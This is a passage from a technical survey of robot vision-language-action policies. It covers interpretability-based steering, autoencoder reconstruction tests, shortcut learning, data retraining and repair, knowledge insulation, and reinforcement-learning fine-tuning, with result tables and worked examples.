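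### Steering with a single feature

To steer π0.5, Swann and colleagues add a feature's direction v to the activation y at every token:

y′ = y + αv,

where α sets the strength. They begin at the tenth time step of a LIBERO rollout and continue to the end. The policy still receives new camera images after every five actions.

They tried two general features from layer 5 on three tasks each. Feature 128 is normally active when the hand is lined up above an object before a grasp. When they added it, the robot moved to the correct object and hovered over it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries something to its destination. When they added it, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way.

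These changes are specific, fit the labels and occurred on several tasks, so they are better evidence than a fall in success alone. However, they were demonstrated on only a handful of tasks, without success rates. The random directions mentioned above show how far an arbitrary edit moves the hand, but a proper control would count how often such edits also produce hovering. In both cases, steering stopped the robot from completing its task.

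Swann and colleagues also report that steering with many features that had clean activation patterns had little or unpredictable effect, so a feature with a convincing label may not be useful for steering. They ran all their March 2026 experiments in simulation. According to Grant and colleagues, the later conference version includes a real-robot experiment that steers which object π0.5 chooses when its instruction is empty.

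### Low reconstruction error, failed rollouts

If an autoencoder's features capture what a policy uses, replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ should preserve the policy's behaviour. Grant and colleagues tested this in closed-loop rollouts, one layer at a time. They compared autoencoders that reconstruct each token separately with autoencoders trained on the average of all the action tokens. For the second type, they copied the single reconstruction back to every position.

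| Policy | No autoencoder | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens | Error with separate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 |

On π0.5, averaging across positions cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoders explained more than 95% of the variation they were trained to reproduce. Both results are possible because the autoencoders were trained to reproduce the average, which omits the differences between positions. For example, if one coordinate is 11 at the position for an early action in the chunk and 9 at the position for a later one, an autoencoder that returns 10 reproduces their average exactly. But the policy then receives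 10 at both positions and can no longer distinguish the two actions. Grant and colleagues similarly report that the averaged version no longer distinguishes approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task.

Even with separate tokens, reconstruction error did not predict how far the success rate fell. X-VLA had an error of 0.008 and its success rate fell by about 45 percentage points, while OpenVLA-OFT had an error nine times as large and fell by about 15. Reconstruction error gives more weight to directions that vary more, but a policy may depend heavily on a direction that varies little.

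The averaged results for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 need caution. In a separate test with single layers, Grant and colleagues report that replacing activations with averaged reconstructions left success at 3.3% and 2.0%, compared with 80.4% and 82.6% in the table. The π0.5 result is firmer because they repeated it in two layers on all four LIBERO suites, with k = 32 and k = 128. Averaging gave 13 successes in 480 rollouts, compared with 314 for separate tokens. Separate tokens gave about 45% success with k = 32 and about 85% with k = 128, and the higher rate was close to that of the unmodified policy. Using fewer active features makes the list easier to read, but in these runs it left out more of what the policy needed.

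The original OpenVLA did even worse. Its autoencoders explained 87% to 96% of the variation in activations, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced success to zero. Grant and colleagues argue that small errors change which of 256 bins OpenVLA picks for each number in an action, and then accumulate over the action's seven tokens. A shift to a neighbouring bin would barely change the arm's movement, so many of the shifts were probably larger. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions, tolerated inserted autoencoders much better.

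These tests are relevant to the finding that most features are memorised, because Swann and colleagues also averaged tokens. Grant and colleagues found that autoencoders using averaged tokens gave 0% success on the Object suite in layers 0 to 12 of π0.5's vision-language model, and 60% to 85% in layers 14 to 17. Swann and colleagues' most detailed results come from layer 5. Their autoencoders have different settings and may have kept more information, but their dictionary probably omits much of what π0.5 uses at that layer. This problem affects their steering experiments less, because they add a direction to the original activation rather than replacing it.

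Many other edits also keep the original activation and add only a change:

h′ = h + Wᵀ(z_edited − z).

This is a sensible way to steer with an imperfect dictionary. But if z is unedited, h′ equals h exactly, so we can't judge whether the dictionary is complete from the fact that the policy still works under this scheme.

On their project page, Swann and colleagues present their measures' ability to assess the generality of features without rollouts as an advantage. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses with little effort. But a set of features should count as an explanation of a policy only after the policy has been run on reconstructions from those features, and a single feature should be considered a cause only if editing it changes behaviour in rollouts more than a random edit of the same size.

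### Other ways to find a direction

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) steers robot policies without an autoencoder. It uses the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which processes one token at a time, and interprets its internal directions by finding the words in the model's vocabulary closest to them, such as "fast". Holding the corresponding neurons at a chosen value changed the speed and lift height of OpenVLA and a version of π0, and the method also steered a real UR5 arm. These edits change how the robot moves, but they don't necessarily make it more successful at its tasks.

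Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine a linear observer with a linear controller. The observer is a probe that estimates a quantity as w·h + b. The controller then makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the estimate to a target:

change = w × (target − estimate) / ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4), the probe's estimate is 2 and the target is 7, the change is (3, 4) × 5/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the estimate by exactly 5. If the estimate is already on target, this method changes nothing, whereas steering with a constant α still makes a change. Grant and colleagues report that the method changed π0.5's grasp and choice of object on a real robot. However, the method guarantees only that the probe's estimate reaches the target. The arm's behaviour will change accordingly only if the policy uses the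 direction that the probe found.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) return to autoencoders but label the features differently. They pick out key moments in the hand's movement, cluster them into events within each task by appearance, robot state and timing, and look for features tied to each event. Suppressing those features lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5, as Grant and colleagues report. An informative baseline for this test would suppress equally active features that have no link to the event.

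*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares activations from successful and failed rollouts, finds the directions that best separate the two, and pushes one layer's activations towards the region typical of success. Grant and colleagues report that this raised success on the commanded task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, compared with the same policies without steering. Rollouts that succeeded under steering stayed close to the average path of earlier successes, while many that failed drifted back to the path of earlier failures. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the region is linked to carrying out the task. Some of the match is to be expected anyway, since a robot that has just grasped the cup sees what successful robots saw.

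Steering with a simple difference of average activations can work as well as steering with autoencoder features. Grant and colleagues also tried this in their experiment with a filler instruction. They took the average difference between the activations of π0.5's vision-language model under the real instruction and under the filler, and added it at an early layer. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size. At a slightly later layer, the average difference gave 74 successes and a direction built from 32 autoencoder features gave 64, a gap small enough to be chance. If the autoencoder has an advantage, it is in helping researchers decide what to look for.

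### Has steering made policies more robust?

Only a few of these studies tried to make a policy succeed more often. The largest reported gain is in navigation, where *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports that AwareVLN, a policy that moves a robot by following written instructions, succeeded in 37.2% of real-world trials without steering and 74.4% with it. The steering direction makes the policy write out its reasoning before it acts. The direction was computed in simulation but still worked with a real camera.

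However, the protocol favours the steered policy. The unmodified policy always went first, and the researchers applied steering only when an operator saw that it had chosen wrongly or was stuck in a loop. The steered score therefore counts every unsteered success plus any trial that succeeded when given a second chance. The percentages are consistent with 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials, which would mean that 16 of the 27 failures became successes with steering. Some of those 16 might also have succeeded if the operator had restarted the policy or applied a random edit. In a separate test that did include random edits, the chosen direction raised the share of decisions with written reasoning to between 20% and 100%, depending on its strength, while random directions never exceeded 3%. The edit clearly causes reasoning, but these results do not show how much of the doubled success comes from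 that reasoning.

Steering can also make a policy less reliable. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a strong constant push towards higher speed kept the robot fast but substantially lowered its success, especially among clutter. The remedy was to vary the strength during the rollout, using a controller that reacts to the gap between the desired and the measured behaviour. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 75% success when it started from the first one's settings and 65% when it started from scratch. (The reinforcement learning trained only the controller, and the VLA stayed as it was.)

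Restoring a missing instruction is not quite robustness, because Grant and colleagues computed the edit from rollouts in the same scene with the real instruction. Anyone able to make the edit could have given the instruction instead. They also cite Li (2026), who found that blending the averaged instruction activations of two tasks made π0 chain the two behaviours into a new task. This extends what the policy can do with skills it already has. Li also found that π0 ties object names to the places where the objects stood in the demonstrations, so the combined skills may still fail when an object moves.

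Steering experiments have shown that certain directions affect behaviour, but there is still little evidence that steering makes policies more robust. COAST provides the strongest evidence, because it raises the policy's success rate on its assigned task. But a higher success rate under familiar conditions could come from correcting occasional mistakes, and would not imply that the policy performs better when the camera is moved.

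LIBERO-Plus could be used to test steering directly. One would compute the direction and set its strength using only the standard tasks, then test three versions of the policy under each type of change: unsteered, steered, and with a random edit of the same size. π0 did so badly with a changed camera that there is plenty of room for improvement. The same three versions should also be run on the standard tasks, where performance has more room to fall than to rise.

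## Changing the training data

Retraining the policy on different data, or changing what it learns from the same data, is a more common response to a failure than steering. The robot policies in this section learned by imitation. The methods for corrupted logs, near the end, use offline reinforcement learning.

### How a policy learns a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) recorded two tasks on a real robot arm, using a different camera for each task. Every demonstration had a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table.

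| | "Place tissue bag into the plate" | "Place snack bag into the plate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left camera | 20 demonstrations | none |
| Right camera | none | 20 demonstrations |

A policy that uses the instruction fits this data perfectly, but so does one that uses only the camera the picture came from. The second policy has learned a shortcut, meaning it relies on something that predicts the right action in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Only examples from the two empty cells can distinguish the policies.

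Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on pairings of this kind and tested it on the missing ones, where it succeeded in 20% of trials. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the other task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6.

To measure how strongly the task u and the camera v go together, they use normalised mutual information,

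2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where H is the average number of bits needed to specify a factor and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. In the table above, all three quantities are 1 bit, so the measure is 1, its maximum.

Filling the empty cells would bring the measure to 0. Xing and colleagues tried an easier fix, adding demonstrations of a third task recorded with both cameras. If the third task makes up half of each camera's data, H(u) rises to 1.5 bits, I falls to 0.5 bits, and the measure drops to 0.4. In the experiment, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success on the missing pairings rose to 75%.

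The data did not guarantee this result, because a policy could fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third task and relying on the camera for the other two. Using the instruction for all three tasks was apparently easier for π0 to learn, but this may not be true of another network. The test was small. The protocol describes ten trials for each of the two missing pairings, and success rose from 4 in 20 to 15 in 20.

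More varied training data can strengthen a shortcut. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2, each shared by five tasks, to 10, one for each task. The measure rose from 0.46 to 1, and the success of MiniVLA, a small autoregressive VLA, on new pairings of viewpoint and task fell to zero. Widening the range of viewpoints within each group of tasks, which brought the groups' ranges closer together, weakened the shortcut in MiniVLA, π0 and a diffusion policy. Adding object positions helped MiniVLA and π0 but not the diffusion policy, which receives no instruction.

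Large robot datasets have the same structure because they combine collections that different laboratories recorded in their own rooms. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open one, has over a million episodes, but Xing and colleagues found that its parts share only 165 of about 182,000 tasks. When they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the dataset. They have not identified which cues these policies use, so the link to the dataset's structure is well supported only in the small experiments.

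### Retraining on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 deliberately varied trajectories. They produced these by replaying the actions from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping only the attempts that still succeeded. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent, for the retrained policy and for a version trained jointly on the four standard suites.

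| Change | Included in the new data? | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Yes | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 |
| Robot start | No | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Language | Yes | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Light | Yes | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| Background | Yes | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| Noise | Yes | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| Layout | Added objects only | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 |
| All | | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

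The camera gain is large, but the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so the gain mostly measures success at views close to familiar ones. The improvement on new starting poses may not be generalization to a change missing from the training data, because the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT models, trained separately for each suite, already scored 31.9% there, slightly more than the retrained policy. The layout gain is also hard to interpret, because the test category includes moved target objects and the new data did not. They were left out because automatically generated trajectories for them were unreliable.

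Cui and colleagues also tested the retrained policy on the hardware faults of LIBERO-RIG, which better shows how far the gains generalize. Success rose from 70.1% to 86.7% with a turned external camera and from 59.0% to 78.7% with a moved one. They state that success under every other fault stayed within two points of the original policy's, but their results show a rise from 87.4% to 92.2% with a different lens. Success with a remounted wrist camera was 72.3%, compared with 73.0% before retraining, so practice with one camera did not help with the other. Retraining also did not help when the arm moved in miscalibrated directions (66.3% versus 67.3%) or received commands at the wrong rate (65.3% versus 66.1%). The replayed actions were all correct for a healthy arm, so the policy was never trained on examples of compensating for a faulty one.

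### Generating new images

Image generators can redraw real recordings from a new camera angle, much as a simulator can with simulated scenes. Xing and colleagues used one called ZeroNVS to redraw every left-camera picture from the right camera's viewpoint, and vice versa. Each redrawn picture kept its original instruction and action, so the new data filled the empty cells of the first table without more robot time. After fine-tuning on this data, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.15 and succeeded in 55% of trials on the missing pairings. The score clearly improved, but the rise in success from 20% is only borderline significant in a test of this size. The difference between this 55% and the 75% achieved with the third task could easily be due to chance.

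In another real-world experiment, the banana originally appeared only with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon only with the right camera and a bare table. Their program swapped the objects by cutting the target out of each picture, filling in the background, pasting the other object in its place and adding the original elsewhere as a distraction. The average shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. They judged this method mainly by the score rather than task success because accurate cutting and pasting is difficult across varied scenes.

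An edited picture is useful for imitation only if the recorded action would still be correct in the edited scene. It usually would be if the edit changes the viewpoint, the lighting or the tablecloth, or adds an object out of the robot's way. If the edit moves the target, the recorded action still leads to the old position, and training on such pairs would teach the robot to miss. Pasting the watermelon where the banana had been keeps the reach correct, but a grip recorded on a banana may not hold a watermelon.

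Editing images cannot reproduce changes in contact or force. An image generator can make a cup look wet or a pot look full, but the recording still contains the joint readings and movements for a dry cup or an empty pot. A video generator can produce a whole clip of a robot doing something new, but the clip has no motor commands. Another model has to infer them from the frames, and its mistakes become wrong action labels. Xing and colleagues caution that they have not shown their edits to work on very large datasets, where the amount of computation and visual artefacts remain obstacles.

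### Protecting what the backbone already knows

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training on robot actions damages the knowledge of words and objects that a VLA inherits from its backbone. In π0, the action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are large, and the resulting gradients flow back through the attention layers into the pretrained backbone.

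Freezing the backbone prevents the damage but still fails, because the backbone was pretrained without robot data and its activations lack information that the action expert needs. On shirt folding, a policy with a frozen backbone scored 0%.

Knowledge insulation gives the backbone its own way to learn about actions. The backbone learns to predict actions as tokens, with the same next-token training it had for text, and it continues to practise on image captions and questions. The action expert learns the continuous actions by flow matching at the same time. In each attention layer, an action position combines information from the backbone (b) and from other action positions (a):

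E = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a,

where the V terms hold the information and the P terms are the attention weights. The stop-gradient operator sg passes its input through unchanged when the network runs, but blocks corrections during training. The backbone's contribution to the attention weights gets the same treatment. The policy then generates actions with the action expert alone, so it keeps π0's speed.

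Driess and colleagues report that, when putting named items into a drawer in unfamiliar rooms, the insulated policy followed instructions better than π0 and completed more of the task than any baseline. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The evidence for the stop-gradient itself is more mixed. A version without it also followed instructions well on table clearing if its training included general vision-language data, so the extra data provides some of the protection. On DROID tasks, the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. All these results come from the developers' tests of their own models.

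Insulation does not remove shortcuts from the robot data. Driess and colleagues write that their policy still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. If the camera images in that data are always enough to identify the task, the policy can learn to ignore a phrase like "snack bag" even when its backbone encodes the meaning correctly.

### Changing the frame of the action

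Most policies express a movement in coordinates fixed to the world. Opening a drawer might require a 5-centimetre pull along the x-axis, (5, 0, 0). If someone turns the cabinet by 90 degrees, the same pull becomes (0, 5, 0), and the policy has to learn it as a different action.

In May 2026, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, proposed an action head called MCF-Proto that first predicts a rotation R from the observation. It then generates the movement in the rotated frame and converts it back:

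movement in the world = R × movement in the local frame.

With a suitable R for each cabinet, the local movement is (5, 0, 0) both times. The head builds local movements by mixing a small set of learned patterns that different tasks can share. Training uses ordinary demonstrations without labels for the frame, and it penalizes abrupt changes in R between time steps.

Yang and colleagues report 66.0% success on LIBERO-Plus when the starting pose changes, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, and 69.7% when the camera changes, compared with 59.7%. When the instruction is reworded, success is 80.1%, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5%, as one would expect because their change affects only the output. The retrained policy of Fei and colleagues does much better with changed cameras (92.8%) but much worse with changed starting poses (30.3%). The two approaches might therefore combine well, though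 the scores come from separate evaluations of different systems.

Yang and colleagues also show that actions vary along fewer directions in the learned frame, about two instead of four by their measure. This is weak evidence about the cause of the robustness, because the network can set R so that the frame turns to follow each movement. Doing so concentrates the actions whether or not the policy performs better in new scenes.

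X-VLA changes the action format in another way, by outputting target positions. It performed well with miscalibrated directions in LIBERO-RIG. Retraining on varied images did not help with this fault.

### Learning from a corrupted log

The remedies so far assume that the recorded data is accurate, but real logs contain sensor noise and wrong rewards, and an attacker may have altered them. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that Decision Transformer tolerates such errors better than several methods that learn action values, especially when data is scarce. The paper's Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques.

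During training, it randomly deletes 10% to 30% of the coordinates in the network's internal representation of each state, action and requested return, so the policy cannot depend on any one of them. It also gives less weight to labels that the network predicts badly. A label with prediction error δ gets the weight

w = exp(−βδ²).

With β = 1, a label with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with an error of 2 gets 0.018. Under plain squared error, the second label would influence the network 20 times as strongly as the first, but with these weights it has only about 0.4 times the influence. When the error on an action or reward is an extreme outlier, the method permanently replaces the recorded value with the network's prediction.

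Xu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the data in simulated walking, kitchen and hand-manipulation tasks. For random corruption, they added noise of up to one standard deviation. For adversarial corruption, they chose the noise that would do the most harm according to a pretrained value function. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Corrupted part | Random: Decision Transformer | Random: robust version | Adversarial: Decision Transformer | Adversarial: robust version |
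| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

The robust version gained most when actions were corrupted, which makes sense because actions are its training targets. It leaves corrupted states in the log because Xu and colleagues considered states too high-dimensional to predict safely. The method also treats any surprising label as suspect, so the policy may learn to ignore or even overwrite a rare but correct manoeuvre in the log.

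Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also repair the states in *ADG*. They found that deleting the bad steps instead did not fully restore the performance of the offline methods they tried, particularly on small datasets. Sequence models such as Decision Transformer fail when steps are missing from a trajectory.

Their repair method uses two diffusion models. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a corrupted log would learn to reproduce the corruption, so they train the first model only at high noise levels, where the added noise hides the difference between clean and corrupted data. This model estimates how much noise each recorded step contains, using the steps before and after it as context, and flags those with too much. The second model trains on the unflagged steps and denoises the flagged ones. Any offline reinforcement learning method can use the repaired log.

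The lowest noise level used in training involves a trade-off. The detection signal is proportional to

ι² × ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ),

where ι is the size of the corruption and ᾱ is the share of the original signal, by variance, that remains at that noise level. With ᾱ = 0.9 the second factor is 9, and with ᾱ = 0.5 it is 1, so less noise makes corruption easier to detect. With too little noise, however, the first model starts to learn the corruption.

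Liu and colleagues tested random and adversarial corruption, applied either to states alone or to states, actions and rewards together. On three simulated walking tasks with randomly corrupted states, repairing the data brought five offline methods, including the Robust Decision Transformer, close to their scores on clean data. The noise in these tests varied from step to step. The method would probably miss a constant error, such as a sensor that was off by the same 2 centimetres throughout the log, because the trajectories would still be smooth and consistent.

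### Which remedy for which failure

If a policy does the wrong task when someone changes the camera or the room, developers should look for pairs of factors that always occur together in the data. They can record the missing combinations, or generate them if the recorded actions remain correct in the generated scenes. Insulation is the better choice when the policy has lost the ability to interpret words or recognise objects, for example when it fails on objects that the original vision-language model recognises.

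If a policy fails under new external camera views, its training data should include varied images that cover the range of views expected in use. If it fails from new starting poses, it needs a different action frame or demonstrations that begin in such poses. When the target object moves, the policy needs new demonstrations with new actions. To handle faults in the arm or its controller, it needs data in which the correct command differs from the usual one, or an action format that lets it correct itself. For a noisy log, the Robust Decision Transformer is the simpler option if the errors are in actions or rewards, but diffusion-based repair is worth trying if the states are corrupted.

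Sometimes a policy can already do a task, but not reliably. Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, studied π0.5 on 11 simulated tasks that its fine-tuning had not covered but at which it sometimes succeeded. Training it to imitate 500 of its own successful rollouts per task improved it about as much as training a critic, a second network that estimates the chance of success and guides the policy's sampling. When the researchers added 1,000 failed rollouts per task, the critic did better than imitation, which can't make use of failures because the policy would learn to repeat them.

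## Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use failed rollouts by making the actions in them less likely. Most methods for this need the probability the policy gives each action, which diffusion and flow policies don't readily provide. Unless noted otherwise, the policies in this section learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation.

### The missing probability

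Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction

Â · ∇ log π(a | o),

averaged over the actions the policy took. The advantage Â is how much better things went after the action than expected from that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, also limits the size of each change. If r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

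min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the policy gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update, so a lucky rollout cannot change it much.

A policy that generates action tokens suits this method well, because multiplying its token probabilities gives the probability of the action.

In a flow policy, the only randomness is the starting noise. The probability density of an action is the density of its starting noise divided by the factor by which the sampler stretches the space around that noise. In the steering example from the first section, two sampling steps turned the noise value 0.8 into the action 0.66. The noise density at 0.8 is 0.29 and the stretch factor is 0.56, so the density of the action is 0.52. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven coordinates each, the stretch factor becomes the determinant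 of a 350-by-350 matrix. *ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual shortcut estimates this quantity with random samples and is least accurate when the policy uses few sampling steps, which a robot needs to act quickly.

Diffusion policies that add fresh noise at every step have a different problem, because an action's probability is an integral over the many noise sequences that can lead to it.

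### Treating each sampling step as a decision

Ren and colleagues avoided this integral in 2024 with a method called DPPO. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner chunk from a Gaussian whose mean and variance are known, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute. DPPO treats every denoising step as a decision in its own right. The situation is the observation plus the partly denoised chunk, the decision is the next chunk, and the reward arrives only once the robot has carried out the final one. The log-probability of the whole sampling path is a sum:

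log π(a⁰, …, aᴷ | o) = log p(a⁰) + Σ log p(aᵏ⁺¹ | aᵏ, o).

The robot carries out only aᴷ, but Zhang and colleagues prove that using the probability of the whole path still gives the correct gradient of the expected return. The drawback is a longer chain of decisions. A rollout with 50 chunks and ten denoising steps per chunk has 500 decisions.

A flow policy has no noise in its intermediate steps, so ReinFlow adds some:

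x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o) + σ(x(τ), τ, o) · fresh noise.

A small extra network learns the noise level σ together with the velocity v. In the steering example, the first step took 0.80 to 0.40. If σ is 0.1 and the noise happens to take the sample to 0.50 instead, the derivative of the step's log-probability with respect to v is

δ · (0.50 − 0.40) / σ² = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 5.

Training raises the velocity at this point if the resulting action turns out better than expected and lowers it if the action turns out worse. Without noise, the sample would always land on 0.40, so there would be nothing to compare.

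After fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues discard the noise network and run the policy as an ordinary flow. On three simulated manipulation tasks with camera input, ReinFlow's success rates were comparable to DPPO's, and it used one sampling step on two tasks and four on the third, compared with five for DPPO. Across all their tasks, it needed about 63% less computing time. The amount of noise mattered more than any other setting. For a simulated four-legged walker, a fixed noise level σ of 0.01 left the reward near its starting level, while noise above a certain threshold produced policies with three times the reward.

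### Choosing the noise or reweighting the data

Reinforcement learning can also adjust the generator's input instead of the generator itself. A 2025 method called DSRL trains a small policy to pick the starting noise for a frozen diffusion policy. If a new obstacle blocks the right-hand route in the steering example, the small policy can learn to pick negative noise values, which lead left. This method needs no action probabilities from the large model and cannot damage its weights. However, it can only select from actions the frozen policy already produces. In the steering example, two-step sampling turns noise x into tanh(x), which stays between −1 and 1, so no choice of noise can produce a sharper turn than those limits allow.

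Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, keep the ordinary flow-matching loss and multiply each example's contribution by exp(α × reward). After n rounds of sampling from the policy and retraining on the weighted samples, an action's share is proportional to

original share × weightⁿ.

Two actions that start at 50% each and are reweighted by 2 and 1 each round reach 97% and 3% after five rounds. This loss of variety is a problem for image generators, but Pfrommer and colleagues consider it desirable in control. It is less desirable if someone plans to search over the policy's samples later.

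They also add random variation to the sampled chunks to reach actions outside the data. Their other method uses a learned reward model to score each chunk against a group of alternatives, and its cost was generally 50% to 85% lower than imitation's. Both results come from a simulated unicycle.

### How a critic's errors mislead the policy

Diffusion-QL trains a diffusion policy on logged data with the help of a critic Q(o, a), which estimates the return that follows an action. It minimises

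imitation loss − η · Q(o, a),

where a is an action sampled from the policy and η sets how much the critic counts. The gradient passes from the critic's score into the action and from there into the policy, so this method doesn't need the action's probability either. It does need the critic to be right about the actions the policy moves towards.

Suppose a robot carries a cup at speed a, and the true value of a speed is 2a − a². Going faster helps up to a speed of 1, and beyond that the cup starts to spill. The log contains only speeds from 0 to 0.5. A critic that fits a straight line, 1.5a, is off by less than 0.07 in that range. Let the imitation loss be (a − 0.25)², the squared distance from the average logged speed. The best speed under the combined objective is then 0.25 + 0.75η.

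| Weight η | Chosen speed | Critic's estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.75 | −1.25 |

A small weight improves the policy within the range of the data. A weight of 1 moves the policy outside that range, where it happens to work. At a weight of 3, the critic's estimate is highest, but the cup spills. The mistake can't be detected from the log, because the log has no data at a speed of 2.5.

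Overestimates also spread, because critics usually learn from the reward plus their own estimate for the next situation, assuming the policy will take the action that looks best there. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 0.5 too high. If this happens at every later step and the discount factor is 0.9, the overestimate can build up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

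Zhang and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates of this kind can bias the updates and destabilise training. Keeping the policy close to the data limits the damage, but it also limits improvement. When they loosened a penalty that held a simulated humanoid near its pretrained behaviour, it learned much better movements. They could do this because the humanoid was learning online, where a bad action soon receives a low reward. PPO also has a critic, but it scores situations instead of actions, and the policy is never trained to pick the action with the highest estimated score.

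### Which kinds of robustness improve

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on one simulated task, in which a robot arm puts an object on a plate. Both policies started from OpenVLA. Training varied the table's appearance (16 versions), the object (16 kinds) and the positions of the object and plate.

The imitation policy learned from 16,000 motion-planner demonstrations because performance levelled off at about that number. The other policy learned from only 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. This took about 42 hours on one graphics card. The table gives each policy's success rate, averaged over three random seeds, and the share of its normal success that it kept.

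| Test | Imitation | PPO | Kept by imitation | Kept by PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Vision: new table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Vision: strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Vision: strong noise over the image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Semantics: new object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Semantics: reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
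| Semantics: choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 38% | 62% |
| Execution: new positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| Execution: new starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Execution: object moved during the rollout | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two methods are comparably robust to visual changes, which is true of the share of training performance each retained. In absolute terms, PPO did better on every visual test, by 7 to 16 percentage points, roughly the same lead it had under training conditions. Its lead was larger with unfamiliar objects and largest when the arm or the object was in an unexpected position.

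The last row is relevant to whether training on reward makes a policy rely more on an object's current position, a question raised in the section on activations. The object jumped to a new place at the fifth time step, so a policy replaying a fixed movement would have missed it. The PPO policy usually found it. This evidence is only behavioural, but it fits what Liu and colleagues saw in recorded rollouts, where the PPO policy tried again after missing an object and the imitation policy carried on.

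Demonstrations that include recoveries, which a motion planner seldom produces, might provide some of the same benefit without any reward, but the study does not test this.

Liu and colleagues also tried two algorithms that are popular for language models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and scores each rollout relative to others in a group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from recorded pairs in which one rollout was better than the other. PPO outperformed both, with two seeds per method. Liu and colleagues suspect that group comparisons become unreliable when every action changes what the robot faces next, and that sparse rewards make it hard to tell which of two rollouts was better. They did not test either explanation. DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned only from a fixed dataset.

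### A policy that hardly changed

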